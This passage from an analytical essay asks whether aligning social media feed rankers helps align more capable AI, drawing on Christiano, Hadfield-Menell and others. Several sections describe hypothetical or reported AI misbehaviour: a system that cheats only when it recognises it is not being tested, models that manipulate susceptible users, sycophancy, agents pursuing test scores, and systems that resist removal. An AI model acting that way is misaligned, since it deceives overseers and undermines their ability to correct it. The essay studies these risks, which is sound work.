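Many of these remedies offer people a chronological feed, an option the public seems to like. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, in a poll that Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) covered in August. But among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones.

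Sky TG24 suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to appreciate it. That would be a preference shift, but people who already like ranked feeds may use social media more. Age could also explain part of the difference, since the preference for chronological feeds depends strongly on it. A poll at one point in time can't separate these explanations. It does show that the answer depends on how users are counted, since a poll counts everyone equally, while a company that follows engagement gives most weight to its heaviest users.

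The experiments are less encouraging than the poll, since switching to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on people's political attitudes in 2020 or 2023. This may be because people keep following the accounts a ranker led them to. If so, Australia's notification may matter more for new users than for people who have had a ranked feed for years.

Platforms say people claim to want a chronological feed but then use it less (Hutchinson, 2026, *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*). Hutchinson replies that less scrolling might be good for users. The Twitter audit partly supports both sides, since users slightly preferred the ranked selection overall but not its political posts.

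A chronological feed is also biased, because it favors accounts that post often. If someone follows 50 accounts, and 49 of them post once a day while the other posts 51 times, that account supplies more than half of their feed. Cass Sunstein told the Harvard Gazette that he likes recommendation algorithms because they don't show him things he doesn't care about, such as hockey and Jell-O. He wants a legal right not to be manipulated, which would allow ranked feeds unless they exploit people's weaknesses or lack of information. The woman on X might also prefer this to a chronological feed, which would still show her every angry post by the people she follows.

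## What this work offers for aligning more capable AI

Some people work on feeds mainly because they worry about future AI. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1–10% of the problem of aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They could also imagine the true figure being 0.1% or 90%. That range is so wide that their arguments are more useful than the estimate itself.

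Supporters argue that feed rankers and more capable systems fail in the same way, because both optimise a proxy too strongly. They also argue that live platforms give researchers real feedback on a huge scale, and that methods and people can move from one problem to the other. They expect better feeds to make society better able to handle later risks from AI.

### Near-term and long-term concerns

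Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described near-term concerns about AI as "immediate or imminent challenges" and longer-term ones as less certain. They also saw a seemingly separate research community for each. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object that this division mixes up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are.

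The confusion can lead people to argue past each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument didn't assume it was coming soon. The two men really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk now.

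Rankers already exist, but that makes feeds clearly "near-term" on only one of the four questions. A bad mood after scrolling may pass in a day, but the accounts people follow and the habits authors learn could last for years. Researchers have measured some effects fairly precisely and others hardly at all. The harm to each person may be small, but billions of people use feeds. Prunkl and Whittlestone chose to study the lasting effects of current and fairly near AI because they thought others had neglected these effects. Some work on feeds belongs in that area too.

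### The same failure in stronger systems

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped prove the theorem about attributes that a proxy omits, treats present and future concerns as versions of one problem. In Imbue's interview *The value alignment problem in AI*, he said AI systems are biased towards optimising what is easy to measure. He fears a world in which resources gradually shift from things people care about to "shallow measurements of value", and sees good evidence that many systems are already causing this shift.

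Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes how the same process could end in disaster. Machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which he thinks could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". It is easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, and easier to raise their reported satisfaction than to help them live well. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* points out that people also find measurable goals easier to pursue, so the argument depends on the difference being much larger for machine learning. The critic isn't convinced that the scenario is likely enough to worry about, but doesn't claim to have a decisive objection.

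The mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang (len.hoang.lnh on the Effective Altruism Forum) argued that anyone worried about AGI should worry about the most sophisticated maximisers in use. He thought these were recommenders, because companies had put far more money and computing power into them than into GPT-3, a comparison that is now out of date. A system with an ordinary task can still be harmful, because its capability is separate from its aim. The argument applies at least as well to today's text generators. Some incidents with AI agents in 2026 also involved pursuing a test's score.

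The similarity is real, but it doesn't show that aligning ranking systems would align more capable AI. Hadfield-Menell finds the same structure in executive pay, and that doesn't imply that reforming executive pay would align AI. Companies began paying chief executives largely in shares because the executives had paid too little attention to the share price, and he suspects that some of the stock market's harmful side effects come from how well this worked. The shared structure is still a reason to worry that a proxy which worked well under weak optimisation may fail under strong optimisation.

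This work also covers only half of Christiano's essay. The other half is about systems that seek influence. He expects training to produce some of these by accident, and he expects them to spread unless people remove them. No experiment on feeds has tested how to do that.

### Feedback from live platforms

A researcher with a new idea for aligning AGI has no AGI to test it on. Vendrov and Nixon argue that testing ideas on recommenders would let researchers discard bad ones sooner and develop better judgement. Platforms also face real attacks from intelligence agencies trying to influence elections and companies trying to push their own sites up search results. These attackers have far more resources than any team a platform could hire to test its own defences.

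Live platforms have taught companies things that a short trial or a simulation would probably have missed. At Facebook and YouTube, the effect of quality ranking on use reversed after months or years. OpenAI recognised how sycophantic its GPT-4o update was only after the public had used it. But companies keep most of this knowledge to themselves. Hadfield-Menell told Imbue that universities are bad at tracking what happens in deployed systems, so they treat failures that belong to a pattern as isolated.

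People could also draw the wrong lesson from this work. Companies usually correct a ranker after a problem appears, but a more capable system might do lasting damage before anyone could correct it. Vendrov and Nixon worried that people who get used to recommenders that seem kind and reliable may hand more decisions to AI systems, even if the methods that aligned the recommenders stop working above some level of capability.

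### Methods and people

Hadfield-Menell argues that ranking systems and language models are both built with too little information about what people value. A platform may have billions of records of what people do, but if it simply shows them what they are likely to click on, it has made only one decision about what is good. That decision contains little information about people's values, however carefully the platform's staff make it. Similarly, he says, language models have billions of parameters but reflect perhaps hundreds of decisions about which data to use. He proposes paying for better information about people's values instead of relying on free data.

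Vendrov and Nixon expected work on this shortage to help with AGI. They wanted recommenders that learn from a small amount of good feedback, understand goals stated in ordinary language, and ask users about their preferences. Some of this has happened since 2019, and text generators have also helped with recommenders. They made it practical to label posts for nineteen values, which makes feeds easier to align. In the other direction, Micah Carroll helped develop ways to penalise recommenders for changing users' preferences, then worked on the same problem in chatbots. The idea of looking for agreement between people who usually disagree has shaped both Community Notes and rules for a chatbot.

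These cases show that ideas and people move between the fields, but not that working on feeds was the fastest way to get those ideas, since Carroll might have made the same progress by starting with chatbots. Hoang calls recommenders a "perfect practice playground" for alignment research, but thinks they may be harder to align than AGI because designers have to get the objective right without an AGI to help them. If he is right about the difficulty, researchers could spend years on the practice problem without solving it.

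A commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's essay recommended using recommenders to test approaches that could also work for much more capable systems. If platforms adopt a cheap fix that can't work for those systems, they will have less reason to pay for research into one that can. A clickbait classifier, for example, improves a feed, but we learn little from it about how to supervise an AI scientist.

### Do platforms lack a method or a motive?

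Another commenter wrote, "This is not a research problem, it's a coordination / political problem." On this view, rankers already maximise engagement, as their owners want, so better methods won't change them.

Vendrov and Nixon had assumed that the research was too difficult and risky for companies to fund, but that companies would adopt aligned recommenders once someone showed that these were practical and profitable. They estimated that 10 to 30 people working for three to five years could bring this forward by three years. A reply in the comments went further, predicting that most companies would optimise for a reliable measure of value to users even if they lost some short-term growth or revenue.

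Experience since then mostly supports the objection. Researchers now have several ways to rank posts by something other than engagement, but platforms have little commercial reason to adopt the ones that reduce use. Facebook, for example, dropped its "bad for the world" ranking because it reduced use.

The work is still relevant to more capable AI, because the developers of such AI also compete. Hoang thinks researchers too often imagine they will design an AGI themselves, when persuading the leading companies to align theirs may be just as hard. If so, the most useful lessons from feeds may be about audits, laws and public pressure.

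Those lessons have limits because the companies' motives differ. X can profit from angry replies while its users and the public bear most of the harm. A company that lost control of a very capable system might be among the victims, so it has a stronger reason to prevent that than X has to make its feed less angry. But it may still take the risk if it thinks a disaster is unlikely and a rival is close behind.

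### What changes as systems become more capable

The table compares current rankers with the kind of system that worries Christiano. The right-hand column is hypothetical, since nobody has built a system that fits the whole description.

| | Feed ranker | Much more capable system |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Mostly engagement, with some survey answers | Approval and test scores, including for work people don't understand |
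| Who can check the output | Users can judge a post, and experiments can test a whole feed | A few experts, or nobody without help from AI |
| Planning horizon | Usually the user's next action | Possibly long plans with many steps |
| Reversibility | Staff can quickly restore old weights, though habits may last | People may depend on the system too much to remove it, or it may resist |
| Who bears the harm | Users, people they deal with and the wider public | Potentially everyone, including future generations |

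Text generators fall somewhere in between. Most people can tell whether a chatbot has written a decent email, but few can check a long mathematical proof.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano gave an example of work that people can't check. An AI proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can either build it and see what happens, or refuse and give up much of what the AI could do for them. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said the most likely risk comes in a world where very few people understand the most important fields.

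Training on approval would make this worse. If reviewers can't tell a sound accelerator design from a flawed one, they will choose the one with the more convincing explanation. A million such choices would teach a system to explain convincingly, but not how to build an accelerator. Collecting more comparisons or choosing a fairer sample of reviewers, as researchers might for a feed, won't solve this.

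One reply is that people can't fully check feeds either. The woman on X can judge each post she reads, but she can't see what a year of such posts has done to her opinions. In the experiment that moved hostile posts, most participants didn't notice any effect on their experience. Researchers detected the change by comparing hundreds of people with a control group. Such experiments can reveal harm that no individual can see. They could also be useful for testing more capable systems, though they can't help with a decision that society can make only once.

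In replies to comments on his essay, Christiano suggested how such harm could stay hidden. He thought that by rewarding behaviour that looks acceptable on video, developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people. But when something had gone badly wrong, the videos would still look fine, and the evidence of a problem would be too complicated for people to understand. Even so, he thought the most likely outcome was that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe.

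### Systems that act strategically

Rankers also don't reason about the people who oversee them, unlike the systems that worry AI safety researchers. If 5% of the posts X shows are provocations, an auditor who randomly samples 2,000 posts will find about 100, because X's ranker doesn't behave better when it's being audited.

Suppose a more capable system cheats on 5% of its real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and never cheats on those. On 2,000 tests, its overseers would catch it cheating about 10 times and estimate a rate of 0.5%. On 20,000 tests, they would catch it about 100 times and get the same wrong estimate, but the larger sample would make it look more certain.

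Platforms have experience with strategic opponents, such as the spammers and foreign agencies that Vendrov and Nixon mention. These opponents are outside the ranker, so platform staff can use the ranker against them, but staff at an AI company might have to rely on a system that is working against them.

Experiments with text generators are closer to this problem. In Williams and Carroll's simulations, models learned to manipulate only susceptible users. They didn't do this to evade oversight, but it could have misled an auditor in much the same way as deliberate evasion. Researchers studying how to oversee strategic systems can therefore learn more from text generators than from rankers that predict the next click.

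### Can people change course later?

X can restore an old set of weights within days, but a society that has handed most of its work to AI may be unable to go back. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to reverse such changes, because AI systems would be doing most of what happens in the world, people would have no alternative to them, and the systems could stop people who tried.

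Carl Shulman, commenting on *What failure looks like*, doubted that society would stay for long in a state where AI was partly aligned and slowly making things worse. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and largely reverse problems such as manipulation by click-maximising feeds. If they had lost the power to do that, he thought they would go on to lose almost all control over the future.

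Social media feeds give reason to doubt the optimistic half of this argument. Companies haven't fully used the existing technical means of reducing the pull of engagement, and more capable AI wouldn't by itself give them a motive to do so. Switching off a system can also leave some of its effects in place, as when people turn off X's ranker but still follow accounts it led them to.

### Would better feeds help society cope?

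Even if no method carried over to more capable AI, better feeds might help people respond to it. Hoang calls recommenders a risk factor because they draw billions of people's attention away from the most pressing problems. A badly informed or bitterly divided society may struggle to agree on rules for AI, as it may to deal with a pandemic.

Researchers have tested only the early steps of this argument. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes a test of two rankers on Bluesky before and after the 2024 American election. The engagement-based ranker amplified emotional and moralising posts, while a new ranker showed promise for making feeds less hostile and more enjoyable. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, five alternative rankers slightly reduced polarization but had no detectable effect on news knowledge. No experiment has tested whether people with better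 feeds make better decisions about a complicated risk, and a calmer public might even pay less attention to AI.

Vendrov and Nixon warned that organisations could use better control over a recommender to suppress criticism of themselves. A company that builds AI and runs feeds could make warnings about its own AI harder to find. Meta is one such company, and Elon Musk has owned companies that do both. Independent checks on rankers could help the public hear warnings about AI, even if the checks did not reduce polarization.

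*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence over the economy, politics and culture through a series of small steps, and that this could end in an existential catastrophe without any single breakthrough or hostile AI. Social media feeds resemble an early step, since systems that predict engagement now choose much of the news that editors used to choose.

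But feeds are only a small part of that scenario. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path in which AI replaces human workers until people can't afford basic needs. A perfectly aligned feed wouldn't give them an income, though it might help them learn what was happening and organise a response.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds that they all assume technology will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. Recent European and Australian action on feeds gives some reason to question this, because governments intervened against a harm that had built up slowly. But they took many years to do so, and it is still unclear whether their measures will work.

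### Where to put limited effort

Rohin Shah replied to Vendrov and Nixon that people whose main aim is to align AGI should do whatever seems best for that, and he didn't expect this to be work on recommenders. He added that the skills needed for recommenders are also useful for some kinds of AGI research, so someone who has them can usually work on AGI directly.

Vendrov and Nixon's own figures support him. They estimated that work on recommenders would reduce risk from AI by 0.01–0.1%. They apparently got this range by taking 1–10% of the benefit others expected from doubling the effort on AI risk. On a logarithmic scale of importance, they scored this indirect benefit at 23 to 26, compared with the published score of 27 that they quoted for risks from AI.

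The same figures make a better case for someone who cares about both problems. The whole problem of aligning AGI was valued at 3 billion years of healthy life annually, so reducing it by 0.01–0.1% would be worth 300,000 to 3 million. The direct benefit of better feeds was estimated at about a million. That could make the work worthwhile even without the indirect benefit, which would be a large bonus. But these numbers are guesses, and neither benefit is well established.

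The attention and money available for AI safety also aren't entirely fixed. Vendrov and Nixon hoped that early successes would attract new funding and researchers, including people who would never have worked on AGI. But if a foundation has a set budget for AI safety, every grant for work on social media feeds leaves less money for research on systems that might deceive their overseers.

Such a foundation would do best to choose projects on feeds whose lessons could also apply to more capable AI. A study of how far a company can optimize a survey score before it stops reflecting what users value would teach something about proxies in general. So would a trial that follows people for a year to find harm they can't report themselves, or a test of how to set one objective for people whose values conflict. Another classifier for ragebait would mostly help X. None of these projects would show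 how to oversee an AI that can detect when people are testing it, so that research needs its own funding.
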